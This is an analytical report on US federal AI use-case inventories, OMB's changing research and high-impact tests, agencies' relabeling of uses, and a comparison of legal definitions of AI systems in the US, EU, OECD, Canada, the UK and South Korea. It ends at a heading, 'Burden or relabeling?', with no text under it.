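Reporting has improved a good deal since 2022. Brookings counted 710 AI uses from 21 agencies in 2023 and 3,611 from 41 agencies in 2025. The 2023 count included no small agencies, while the 2025 count included 11. Twenty-six agencies listed more uses in 2025 than in 2024. OMB now puts the entries into one downloadable file, so researchers no longer have to collect them from dozens of websites. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 55 agencies had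 published either a plan for complying with the AI rules or a written statement on their use of AI. It called this a significant improvement, although the level of detail varied widely.

Better reporting also accounts for some of the inventory's growth. Asked whether new AI or better reporting explained the 2025 increase, Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that it was "probably both and also NASA". NASA had begun listing research it previously left out.

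The IRS audit gives a rough idea of how much difference this can make. The agency's list grew more than twelvefold, from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. But GAO also recorded start dates, and 42 of the 126 projects began before June 2022. Counting only projects still active in 2025, the IRS's use of AI roughly tripled. The rest of the apparent growth came from listing AI the agency already had.

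Agencies also revise their lists after OMB has counted them. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) page shows that the agency first posted its 2025 list on February 10, 2026, almost two weeks after the deadline, and posted a revised version on May 4, about three weeks after OMB published the government-wide file. OMB's April totals may therefore include entries that agencies have since corrected.

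The improvement has not been uniform. Wirtschafter considered HHS's 2025 inventory among the more detailed ones, despite its missing identifiers and privacy links. But Sorelle Friedler, who helped write the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop that the VA's 2025 inventory has less detail than its 2024 one about how the department managed risks and protected veterans from inappropriate uses. She accepted that the VA might still be taking the same care and publishing less about it, but said the change left her with "a lot less confidence" that it was.

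## When the US rules were reworded, how did the inventory change?

Between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, OMB reworded two tests, one for which research projects agencies must list and one for which uses need extra checks. Comparing the inventories before and after is a rough natural experiment, since the agencies did not choose the change. But the administration, the reporting form and the available software also changed in those twelve months, so differences between the inventories may not be due to the rewording.

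### The research exclusion

OMB worded the research exclusion differently in each of three years. In 2023 it told agencies to leave out research and development (R&D), including any use unlikely to enter agency operations, according to a spokesperson in FedScoop's *Increase in Energy's reported AI uses reflects 'enhanced' guidance from White House*. For 2024, OMB used a definition of R&D from its budget instructions, which covers both work that adds to knowledge and work to "devise new applications using available knowledge", so an agency could leave out a tool it was still inventing. The 2025 instructions exclude only basic and applied research, and agencies must still report such research if it aims to produce a particular AI application for the agency. For example, an agency building a model to sort its own telescope images could have left it out of the 2024 inventory but should include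 it in 2025.

NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, cited feedback on the 2024 submission as well as the changed requirements, so the new wording may not account for the whole increase. The list is consistent with her explanation. NASA's *AI Inventory* page describes many of the projects as still in formulation or development, and FedScoop reported that the overwhelming majority of the 400-plus uses in a May 2026 update were pilots or not yet deployed. Far more would be in operation if NASA had suddenly started using 400 new tools.

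The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories, listed 45 AI uses in 2022, 178 in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 340 in 2025. It attributed the 2023 rise to clearer guidance on what counts as R&D. Energy and NASA officials told GAO that a clarified definition of R&D explained their lower totals in 2024. That drop is good evidence that the research wording matters, because agencies could no longer exclude common commercial products in 2024, which should have lengthened their lists. OMB had kept a similar exclusion in its draft of the 2024 guidance but removed it from the final version, according to FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024).

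Even so, the wording does not explain all of the changes in Energy's inventory. Few if any of the 45 uses from 2022 appeared on the 2023 list. The Idaho National Laboratory had operated most of the 2022 uses but had only two in 2023, while the National Energy Technology Laboratory had about 130. A department spokesperson told FedScoop that projects can go inactive when budgets or priorities change. The 2025 rise is consistent with lists changing when the research rules change, but the evidence is weaker than for NASA, whose spokeswoman cited those rules as the reason.

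NASA and Energy together account for 668 of the 1,478 entries that the inventory gained between January 2025 and the 2025 edition, or 45%. Subtracting them from both years changes the growth rate considerably:

| Agencies included | 2024 | 2025 | Entries gained | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,133 | 3,611 | 1,478 | 69% |
| Without NASA (18, then 425) | 2,115 | 3,186 | 1,071 | 51% |
| Without NASA or Energy (79, then 340) | 2,036 | 2,846 | 810 | 40% |

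The 40% figure is not an estimate of how much federal use of AI really grew. It leaves out any new AI the two agencies adopted. It may be too high, because other departments with laboratories could also have added research projects, or too low, because consolidated reporting let agencies take routine commercial uses off the individual list. As a rough comparison, the Justice Department, which does little scientific research, had its list grow from 240 uses to 314, or 31%.

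Some of the growth is surely real. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Generative AI use was also growing before the 2025 rules. At 11 agencies, GAO counted 32 generative uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024, even though two of those agencies, NASA and Energy, listed fewer AI uses overall.

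The added research entries let the public see much more of NASA's AI, but the mandatory safety practices apply to almost none of it. Only one of the agency's 425 listed uses is high-impact. Dooren told FedScoop that NASA first identified three candidates and decided after assessment that they did not meet the high-impact criteria. She said most of the agency's systems stay in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict, and that every use had completed an impact assessment.

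### From two risk labels to one

The second rewording concerns the label that triggers the mandatory practices, and it changed less than Brookings suggests. Brookings describes a move from AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, in 2024, to AI that is "the principal basis" for one, in 2025. But the 2024 memo already defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, in a passage that the consultancy ML Strategies reproduces. The phrase "control or significantly influence" introduced the list of uses presumed to affect rights, as the law firm Seyfarth noted in explaining the rules for hiring software.

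In 2025 OMB used the principal-basis wording in both the definition and the list. Under the 2024 rules, a tool that significantly influenced hiring was presumed to carry the label, and an official had to justify removing it. Under the 2025 rules, an official can conclude that the presumption never applied, because the tool was not a principal basis for the decision.

OMB also shortened the list of presumed uses. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) found that OMB dropped election integrity and a range of educational uses, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) adds a third omission, replicating a person's likeness without consent. Federal agencies run few schools and no state elections, so these cuts probably changed few labels. Friedler and Selbst concluded that the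 set of AI the two memos cover "remains largely consistent".

In 2024 agencies labeled 351 uses as affecting rights or safety, 16.5% of the list. In 2025 they labeled 445 as high-impact, 12.3% of the list. The share could have fallen because the test became stricter or because the list grew. NASA and Energy together listed 765 uses in 2025, of which 30 were high-impact. Without those two agencies, the 2025 share is 415 of 2,846, or 14.6%. The 2024 share without them is at most 17.2%, the figure if neither had labeled any uses that year. Excluding them therefore shrinks the drop from 4.1 percentage points to 2.7 or less, so they account for at least a third of the original drop.

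The choice of baseline matters even more. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported 227 labeled uses in the December 2024 edition, or 12.9% of its 1,757 uses. The share hardly changed from that baseline, but the December edition leaves out the Justice Department, which had labeled 124 of its 240 uses.

Justice is also the department where a tighter test seems most likely to have had an effect. In 2025 it labeled 114 of its 314 uses as high-impact, ten fewer than before, even though its list had grown by 74. The labeled share fell from 52% to 36%. NASA's research projects cannot explain a decline within Justice.

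Tracking individual systems from year to year gives better evidence than comparing totals. Of the about 1,000 uses that Brookings could match by agency and name, 207 had a risk label in 2024. Of those, 175 (85%) kept a label and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained one. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law-enforcement uses. The 32 include machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices and support investigations. The eight that gained a label include uses in health care billing and diagnosis.

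For more than half of the 32 uses (at least 17, or about 8% of the 207), agencies explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. This is the closest thing to a measure of the new test's effect, though an official could have given the same reason under the 2024 definition.

The matched sample leaves out 144 of the 351 uses labeled in 2024. If agencies rewrote the descriptions of the tools whose labels they removed, the 85% figure is too high. The match also does little to explain why the number of high-impact uses rose. Of the 445 high-impact uses, 175 kept a label, eight gained one, and the other 262 have no match in 2024. Some of those 262 must be new systems, but others may be old ones under new names.

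### Same rules, different labels

The 2025 file also has 110 uses that agencies marked as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, about one for every four high-impact uses. This category is new to the inventory, although chief AI officers could already rebut the presumption in 2024, and OMB required them to publish lists of those decisions. The 2024 inventory form asked only whether a use was rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither, so the 110 uses cannot show whether agencies now rebut the presumption more often.

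HHS contributed 13 of them, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. HHS marked two of its 447 uses as high-impact, while Veterans Affairs marked 215 of its 367, or 59%. Across all agencies except Veterans Affairs, the share is 7%.

This contrast predates the 2025 wording, since HHS had labeled only four uses in 2024. Differences in mission explain part of it. The VA runs hospitals, while HHS mostly funds research, regulates medicines and pays for care. Brookings found that health and medical uses make up 45% of the VA's list and 20% of HHS's. But that 20% is still 89 uses, and neither of HHS's two high-impact entries diagnoses or treats anyone. One verifies the identity of adults who apply to sponsor an unaccompanied child, and the other checks identities for a system that supports eligibility workers. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that HHS has "a category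 in high-impact built for them", since the memo covers human health and safety.

None of the four uses that HHS labeled in 2024 still has the label. One is a tool that the department's refugee office uses with the data company Palantir. It takes free-text notices from the border agency and extracts information about parents separated from their children. HHS determined that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and is not a principal basis for any decision. This reading of the memo is plausible because an official still decides what to do about each child. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, replied that the margin for error is "extremely low" when the people affected are separated children.

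A similar change in the same office is harder to judge. In 2024 HHS listed a tool that would recommend which reports about the safety of released children staff should handle first. The 2025 list has a differently named tool for the same reports, described only as extracting facts and checking that the forms are complete. HHS had good reason to remove the label if it stopped using AI to set priorities, but not if it changed only the description. Matching entries by name would miss the change because the titles differ.

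HHS's reasoning is least clear for its nursing scholarships. It plans to use generative AI for "the first cut at scoring" applicants' essays but did not list that use even as presumed high-impact. Because the tool is not in operation yet, the label would not have required HHS to fill in the risk fields, but readers would have learned from it that safeguards were due before launch.

Two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security answered the same question in opposite ways, which is the clearest evidence that diligence and interpretation matter. When an output was not the principal basis for a decision, Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked the use as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Customs and Border Protection marked such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. The memo's phrase is "a principal basis", which means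 a decision can have several. An official who reads it as "the principal basis" will label fewer systems high-impact, and one who reads it as "the sole basis" could exempt almost any system with a human in the process.

Some agencies may have given little attention to whether their AI uses were high-impact. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory in spring 2026. That September, its inspector general called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

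### The April 2026 deadline

An agency that was not ready for the April 3, 2026 deadline on high-impact AI could finish the work, retire the tool, obtain a waiver or reconsider the label. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their inventories before and after:

| Agency | What changed around the deadline |
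|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine risk fields for 90 deployed uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from two deployed uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Labor | Published risk levels for the first time, with one high-impact use |
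| NASA | Posted an update, but had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one pilot; two other high-impact uses had no information on appeals |
| Homeland Security, Justice, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update |

Agencies visibly retreated in only a few cases, removing three labels and retiring or moving back five uses. By comparison, 90 VA uses gained risk information. Retiring a noncompliant tool is also what the memo requires. Moving a tool from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" is proper only if staff have stopped using it, which outsiders cannot confirm from the list.

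An agency may also relabel a use to correct a mistake rather than to evade the rules. The two uses that Energy relabeled were Microsoft's Copilot and a companion tool for building chatbots, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A general office assistant is an unlikely candidate for high-impact status, so the first label may have been wrong. Energy also seems to have mistakenly reported more than it had to for a document search tool at Los Alamos. It filled in the risk fields and reported a waiver from independent review, although the tool didn't need one because Energy had classified it as not high-impact.

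The larger gap is the five departments that posted nothing. Three of them, Justice, Homeland Security and HHS, have 171 of the 445 high-impact uses. One of those uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that Homeland Security agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. OMB had told agencies to update their lists "as appropriate" to reflect compliance, which leaves some room for delay. Homeland Security had also been under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that a shutdown does not excuse missing a deadline everyone knew about, and Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been preparing for similar requirements since March 2024.

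### Is the principal-basis test too narrow?

Wirtschafter called the test "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler argues that high-impact AI usually informs a person who then makes the decision, so officials applying the test have to judge how much the output counted in that person's reasoning. She suggested that the wording confuses some officials and gives a loophole to others who don't want their system covered. In a law review article, she and Selbst found little change in what the memos cover. That finding is compatible with her criticism because it comes from comparing the texts, and her criticism is about how agencies apply them.

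Well before the Trump memo, people disagreed about how many uses the rules should cover. When OMB drafted the first rules, the research institute Data & Society (2023) urged it not to limit the list of presumed uses to systems that directly control outcomes. Other commenters complained that the draft definitions would cover harmless uses. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) explains that OMB responded by adding some presumed uses, removing others and adjusting the definitions. OMB declined to write an exhaustive list because a tool's risk depends heavily on its context and no list could cover every federal mission.

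The same reasoning supports some threshold. In M-25-21, OMB ties the safeguards to AI that "could have significant impacts when deployed", and the safeguards take staff time that many agencies lack. Friedler's alternative is to ask only whether AI is part of the decision process. This would be easier to apply, but it would also cover the search tool that a caseworker uses to find a regulation. OMB could exclude such tools by adding a second test for how much the tool matters, which would bring back the original difficulty.

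Of the matched uses, 85% kept their label, which suggests that most agencies did not use the new memo as an excuse to drop safeguards. Some may have applied the label too widely. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, issued its August 2026 advice partly for agencies that its chief information officer, Adam Starr, called "overly cautious". According to FedScoop, he wrote that they were assuming by default that any AI in hiring was high-impact.

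OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* also gives the fullest official interpretation of the test so far. It advises that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if a suitable official independently checks the underlying data, assesses the logic behind the output and then adopts the work. OPM accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, but argues that a thorough review gives the decision a justification that no longer depends on the AI.

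Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the result. Under OPM's reading, software can assess a candidate, summarize the application and recommend an outcome without any of the mandatory checks. He noted, as OPM's memo does, that labeling a tool high-impact does not forbid agencies from using it.

OPM's standard is demanding if officials follow it, but the inventory has no field that shows whether they do. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully and independently reviews the top 20 files. The ranking is the only basis for the decision on the other 480. An agency could still describe this as human review and not label the tool high-impact. If hiring tools lose their high-impact labels in the 2026 inventory, OPM's advice will be a likely cause, even if OMB doesn't change the wording of the test.

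## How do definitions of an AI system differ between jurisdictions?

Under the US rules, an official first decides whether a piece of software is AI and only later considers how much a decision depends on it. Canada and the UK start largely from the decision, while the EU and South Korea start from the technology. The same tool can therefore be covered in one country but not in another.

Legislators can describe what they want to regulate in three main ways: by technique, such as machine learning; by capability, usually compared with what people can do; or by the role software plays in a decision, regardless of how it works. Most definitions mix these approaches. The US definition, section 238(g), mentions both machine learning and "human-like perception", and OMB applies a test of technique when it interprets the definition to exclude software that runs only on human-written rules.

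### The OECD and EU definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The definition has no legal force of its own, but governments borrow it. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* calls it one of the most widely accepted. The EU put a close relative of it into Article 3(1) of the AI Act, its main law on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that article into seven elements:

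1. An AI system is a "machine-based system", so it runs on computers. The Commission includes quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute.
2. It is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The bar is low. A system qualifies even if a person types in every input, as long as it produces the output by itself.
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning while in use. Because of the word "may", a model that never changes after release also qualifies.
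4. It works "for explicit or implicit objectives". Developers can write a goal into the code, or the goal can arise from the training data. These objectives differ from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.
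5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Its outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". If software recommends a job candidate and a person evaluates the suggestion, the output is a recommendation. If the software applies the suggestion automatically, it is a decision.
7. The outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", which covers anything from a robot arm to a flow of data.

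The OECD text has the same wording on objectives, inference, outputs and environments, but it covers autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." This reads as a remark about AI systems, whereas the Commission treats autonomy as a condition a system must meet. The difference seldom matters in practice because the Commission's condition is easy to meet.

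Whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on the word "infers", because an ordinary payroll program also runs on a machine, serves an objective and produces outputs that affect the world. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, therefore treats inference as the feature that separates AI from conventional software.

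Engineers normally use "inference" for running a finished model on new data. The Commission gives the word a broader meaning that also covers how developers build the system. Its test is whether the system derives its model or algorithm through AI techniques. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, names two families of technique, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The second family draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The OECD also includes both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches.

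### What the EU leaves out

Recital 12 excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The guidelines describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

- Basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database, using an ordinary spreadsheet, or charting sales without recommending how to improve them.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that programmers write. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead and evaluates positions without having learned from data.
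- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.
- Systems that improve mathematical optimization, such as a model that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation.

The boundary between these groups and knowledge-based AI is hard to find. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they use doctors' encoded knowledge to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms, but in the same guidelines it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It also lists sorting among the operations of knowledge-based AI, then gives sorting a database as an example of something that is not AI. An agency with several hundred benefit rules and an engine that chains them together could reasonably argue either that its system is AI or that it isn't.

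Logistic regression causes more trouble, because public bodies and lenders use it so widely. It is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact about the case, such as income or the number of late payments, and each b is a weight. People choose the formula in advance and use the data to set the weights. The guidelines exclude systems that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission reasons that such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". It adds that a system's long-established use may indicate that it is basic.

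Poretschkin finds two problems with this passage. First, according to recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, so a model with that capacity can't be basic. Second, regression models normally have nothing to do with speeding up optimization methods, so it is unclear whether the Commission meant to exclude regression models or only a narrower class of tools.

To sort out the borderline cases, Poretschkin ranks systems by how much the data shape them:

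| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people specify every step | Hand-written rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several listed options to use | Automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | The structure of the model | Decision tree |
| 4 | The structure and the way the model represents its inputs | Large language model |

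If the Commission meant to exclude regression models, Level 1 may fall outside the Act, Level 3 and above fall inside, and Level 2 is in doubt. But fitting weights to data arguably already "derives" a model from data, which would bring in Level 1. The Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, and lenders often do it with logistic regression, so the narrower reading would exclude much of the software used for credit scoring.

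A system's status may also depend on how its developers divided the work between people and algorithms. Two teams could build identical scorecards that fall at different levels. A scorecard is Level 1 if an analyst picks the variables and only the weights come from the data, but Level 2 if an algorithm picks the variables. Poretschkin worked through two realistic credit-scoring workflows and concluded that a regulator must look at the whole workflow, because the role of human experts in development can significantly change how a system is classified.

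The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had an annex listing methods that counted as AI, including general statistical methods. Critics objected that the list would cover much conventional software. A compromise draft from the Council, which represents EU member states, moved the techniques into the recitals and named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The final text dropped the list. When the Commission later consulted on the definition, industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI.

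The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission released a first version in February 2025, just after the definition took effect, and formally adopted the guidelines on July 29, 2025. In *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission promised to update them in light of experience. The EU amended the Act itself through the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026. In *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the law firm Abreu Advogados tells companies to prepare for, among other things, a new definition of safety components and changes to incident reporting and staff training, none of which settles the question about regression.

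### Canada and the UK start from the decision

Canada's federal rules avoid the dispute about inference by attaching duties to automated decision systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (April 2023 version) defines such a system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Its examples of techniques include rules-based systems, regression and neural networks. The directive also defines artificial intelligence, as technology for tasks that would ordinarily require "biological brainpower", but that definition has little effect on which systems the duties cover.

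The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

1. A department uses the system. About 97 federal institutions qualify, but some, including the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt under their own statutes.
2. The department developed or bought it after April 1, 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
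3. It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Deciding on a permit, appointing a public servant and opening an investigation into someone's conduct all qualify.
4. It assists or replaces human judgment.
5. It is in production. A pilot counts if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

The fourth condition is broad enough to cover any system that gives an officer a score, a summary or other information at any stage, even if the officer makes the final decision. Canada's approach is therefore close to Sorelle Friedler's suggestion for the US, which was to ask whether the software is part of the decision process at all.

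The condition also excludes software that performs calculations or applies straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, because such software does not replace judgment. The guide's example is a program that restricts eligibility to people aged 18 or over because the regulation clearly requires it. But a simple set of fixed rules can be in scope, even without machine learning, if officials drew up the criteria from their own experience and discretion.

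Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes changes to transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. The test in the scope guide, dated the same day, is still whether a system assists or replaces judgment.

The UK also regulates by role, but keeps a loose technical condition. Public bodies publish details of their algorithmic tools using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) defines such a tool as a "product, application, or device" that helps with a specific problem "using complex algorithms". The government intends the term to cover AI, statistical modeling and other complex algorithms, but does not define "complex".

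A UK central government body must publish a record of an algorithmic tool if the tool meets either of two tests. The first is that it has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". Significant influence includes meaningful assistance, so a tool that scores or triages cases can qualify even though people make the decisions. Public effect means an impact on members of the public, such as a change in someone's eligibility for a program. The second test is that the tool "directly interact[s] with the general public". Tools being piloted count, but tools at earlier stages of development do not. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) repeats both tests.

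Under this approach, the same software can be in or out of scope depending on its use. In one example from the UK policy, an archive that uses a program to convert handwriting in old documents into text doesn't need a record, but the program may be in scope if a department uses it on paper application forms, because some applicants could lose out if it reads their style of handwriting badly. The policy also covers a model that scores individuals' priority for a service, but not one that forecasts total demand.

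### South Korea compares software with people

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act defines both AI and AI systems. It defines AI by capability, as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", and its examples include the abilities to reason, learn, perceive, judge and understand language. The quotation is from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

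An AI system must also meet several other conditions, most of which appear in the OECD's definition. It must be "AI-based", pursue a given objective, and infer results, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, that affect a real or virtual environment. It must also have "various levels of autonomy and adaptability". The list of results does not mention content, but the Act defines generative AI separately.

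The Act's stricter duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI systems that can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed area. One such area is decision-making by public institutions that affects the public, such as checking whether people qualify for a service. A Korean agency's eligibility software could therefore fall within a listed area and still not be subject to these duties if it doesn't meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

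South Korea's AI law is still changing. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists amending acts from October 2025 and from January 20, 2026, two days before the main Act took effect. In May 2026 the science ministry proposed changes to the decree that implements the Act. These include adding women with interrupted careers and agricultural workers to the groups the decree treats as vulnerable in relation to AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. The ministry has also begun an early review of the Act itself, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

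### Five systems at the border

The differences are easier to see with particular systems. Suppose a benefits agency has the following five:

- An eligibility calculator checks applicants' age, residence and income against limits in a regulation.
- A robotic process automation script copies entries from a form into a case file and flags mandatory boxes that are empty.
- A logistic-regression model, with weights estimated from past claims, gives a caseworker the probability that a new claim contains an error.
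- A chat assistant on the agency's website, built on a language model, answers the public's questions and directs people to the right page.
- A language-model agent receives a claim, plans what to check, queries databases, requests missing documents and drafts a ruling for an official.

The table gives a verdict for each system and the wording that determines it. A question mark means the verdict is uncertain. The verdicts for Canada and the UK assume that the rules cover the agency and that the system is in use.

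| Definition | Eligibility calculator | Scripted automation | Logistic regression | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 238(g) as OMB reads it | Out: "human-defined rules" | Out: "robotic process automation" | In: "machine learning"; nothing is "too simple" | In: "generative AI" | In: "intelligent software agent" |
| OECD | Out?: "infers" | Out?: "infers" | In?: "infers"; "predictions" | In: "content" | In: "decisions"; "virtual environments" |
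| EU AI Act | Out: "rules defined solely by natural persons" | Out: "automatically execute operations" | Unclear?: "basic data processing" | In: "content" | In: "decisions"; "virtual environments" |
| South Korea | Out?: "infers" | Out?: "infers" | In?: "infers"; "predictions" | In: "understanding of language" | In: "reasoning"; "decisions" |
| Canada | Out: "straightforward criteria as defined in laws" | Out: "clerical nature" | In: "regression"; "score" | Out: "directs a client to government websites" | In: "assists or replaces the judgment" |
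| UK | Unclear?: "complex algorithms" | Out?: "complex algorithms" | In: "statistical modelling"; "scoring" | In: "directly interact with the general public" | In: "significant influence" |

All nine uncertain verdicts concern the three simplest systems. The four definitions of AI (US, OECD, EU and Korean) all cover the chat assistant and the agent, with little room for argument. A language model learns from data, so an agent built on one satisfies any plausible reading of "infers", and the agent does things that legislators compare with human thought.

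The regression model clearly counts as AI in the US, Canada and the UK, but may count as ordinary software in the EU. OMB tells agencies never to exclude a model for being too simple, while the European Commission excludes some models largely because they are simple.

Some rule-based software can count as AI under the EU definition but not the American one. If the agency turned its eligibility calculator into an expert system, with officials' knowledge encoded as rules and an engine to reason from them, the EU could count it as knowledge-based AI. OMB would still exclude it if it ran only on human-defined rules. Neither definition is broader overall, because the EU's may exclude simple statistics that the US includes and cover some hand-written logic that the US excludes.

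The calculator's status could also change in Canada, even if its code and results stayed the same. If the agency's own staff had devised the income limits as a rough guide to hardship, the program would be automating their judgment, and the directive would apply.

The chat assistant is the only advanced system on which jurisdictions firmly disagree. The UK includes it because it interacts with the public. Canada excludes it because directing people to a web page isn't an administrative decision. Canada would, however, include a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer.

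In those two countries, whether the agent is covered also depends on what it is used for. If the agency used it to manage its servers, the agent would probably fall outside both sets of rules, since it would neither deal with the public nor influence a decision about anyone. It would still count as AI in the US, the EU and South Korea. Definitions based on a system's role treat simple systems more consistently, but they can miss powerful software used for internal operations.

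### What research suggests about the choice

Officials have to recognize AI before they can report it, and they may understand it differently than researchers do. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed AI researchers and compared their views with the definitions in published policy documents. They drew on a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which sorts definitions by whether they emphasize thinking or behavior, and by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality.

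In the first survey, 98 researchers rated how strongly they agreed that each of six technologies relied on AI: license plate readers, software that compares booking photos, infrared cameras, binoculars, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the voice assistant Siri. They could also write their own definitions. In the second, 86 researchers chose the characteristics they thought mattered most in a definition and picked a favorite from four sample definitions. Krafft and colleagues then repeated both surveys with people recruited through social media and professional contacts.

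The researchers favored definitions that emphasize technical function, while policymakers tended to compare machines with human thought or behavior. Krafft and colleagues worried that such comparisons fit hypothetical future systems better than software already in use, and so would misdirect regulators' attention. They cited earlier work in which city employees did not regard license plate readers or booking-photo software as AI or machine learning, although both rely on automated recognition of text or faces. If those employees compiled an inventory, they would probably omit such tools in good faith.

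The surveys date from 2019, before the public had chatbots that could hold a conversation, and the participants were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists. The OECD and EU definitions now describe what a system does with its inputs and do not mention human intelligence. Section 238(g) and the Korean Act still compare AI with people, and language models have made that comparison much less hypothetical, since a chat assistant does something like understanding language. The comparison now works worst for ordinary statistical tools, because few people would see a five-variable regression as an imitation of human intellect.

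People also tend to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes familiar. Krafft and colleagues quote John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence": "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The Commission has given this habit some legal weight by treating long use as a sign of basic data processing. But age is a poor guide to potential harm, since a lender using a decades-old method can still wrongly deny someone a loan.

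In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that existing definitions of AI do not meet the basic requirements for a legal definition. He recommends that lawmakers avoid the term "AI" and instead identify the risks they want to reduce, then define the sources of those risks. A source might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the world.

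Schuett's proposal would remove the oddest results in the comparison, because a rule about software that scores benefit claimants would apply whether the score came from a neural network, a regression or a committee's points table. The EU and South Korea go part of the way, since both list sensitive uses, but both also require the software to be an AI system, so coverage still depends on how they define AI. The drawback of Schuett's proposal is that lawmakers must know which risks to name. A list of risky applications from 2019 might well have omitted a general-purpose agent that can both handle benefit claims and rewrite the agency's code. A general definition of AI would cover such an agent from the start, which is a considerable advantage for an inventory because officials use it partly to discover what they have.

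### Burden or relabeling?

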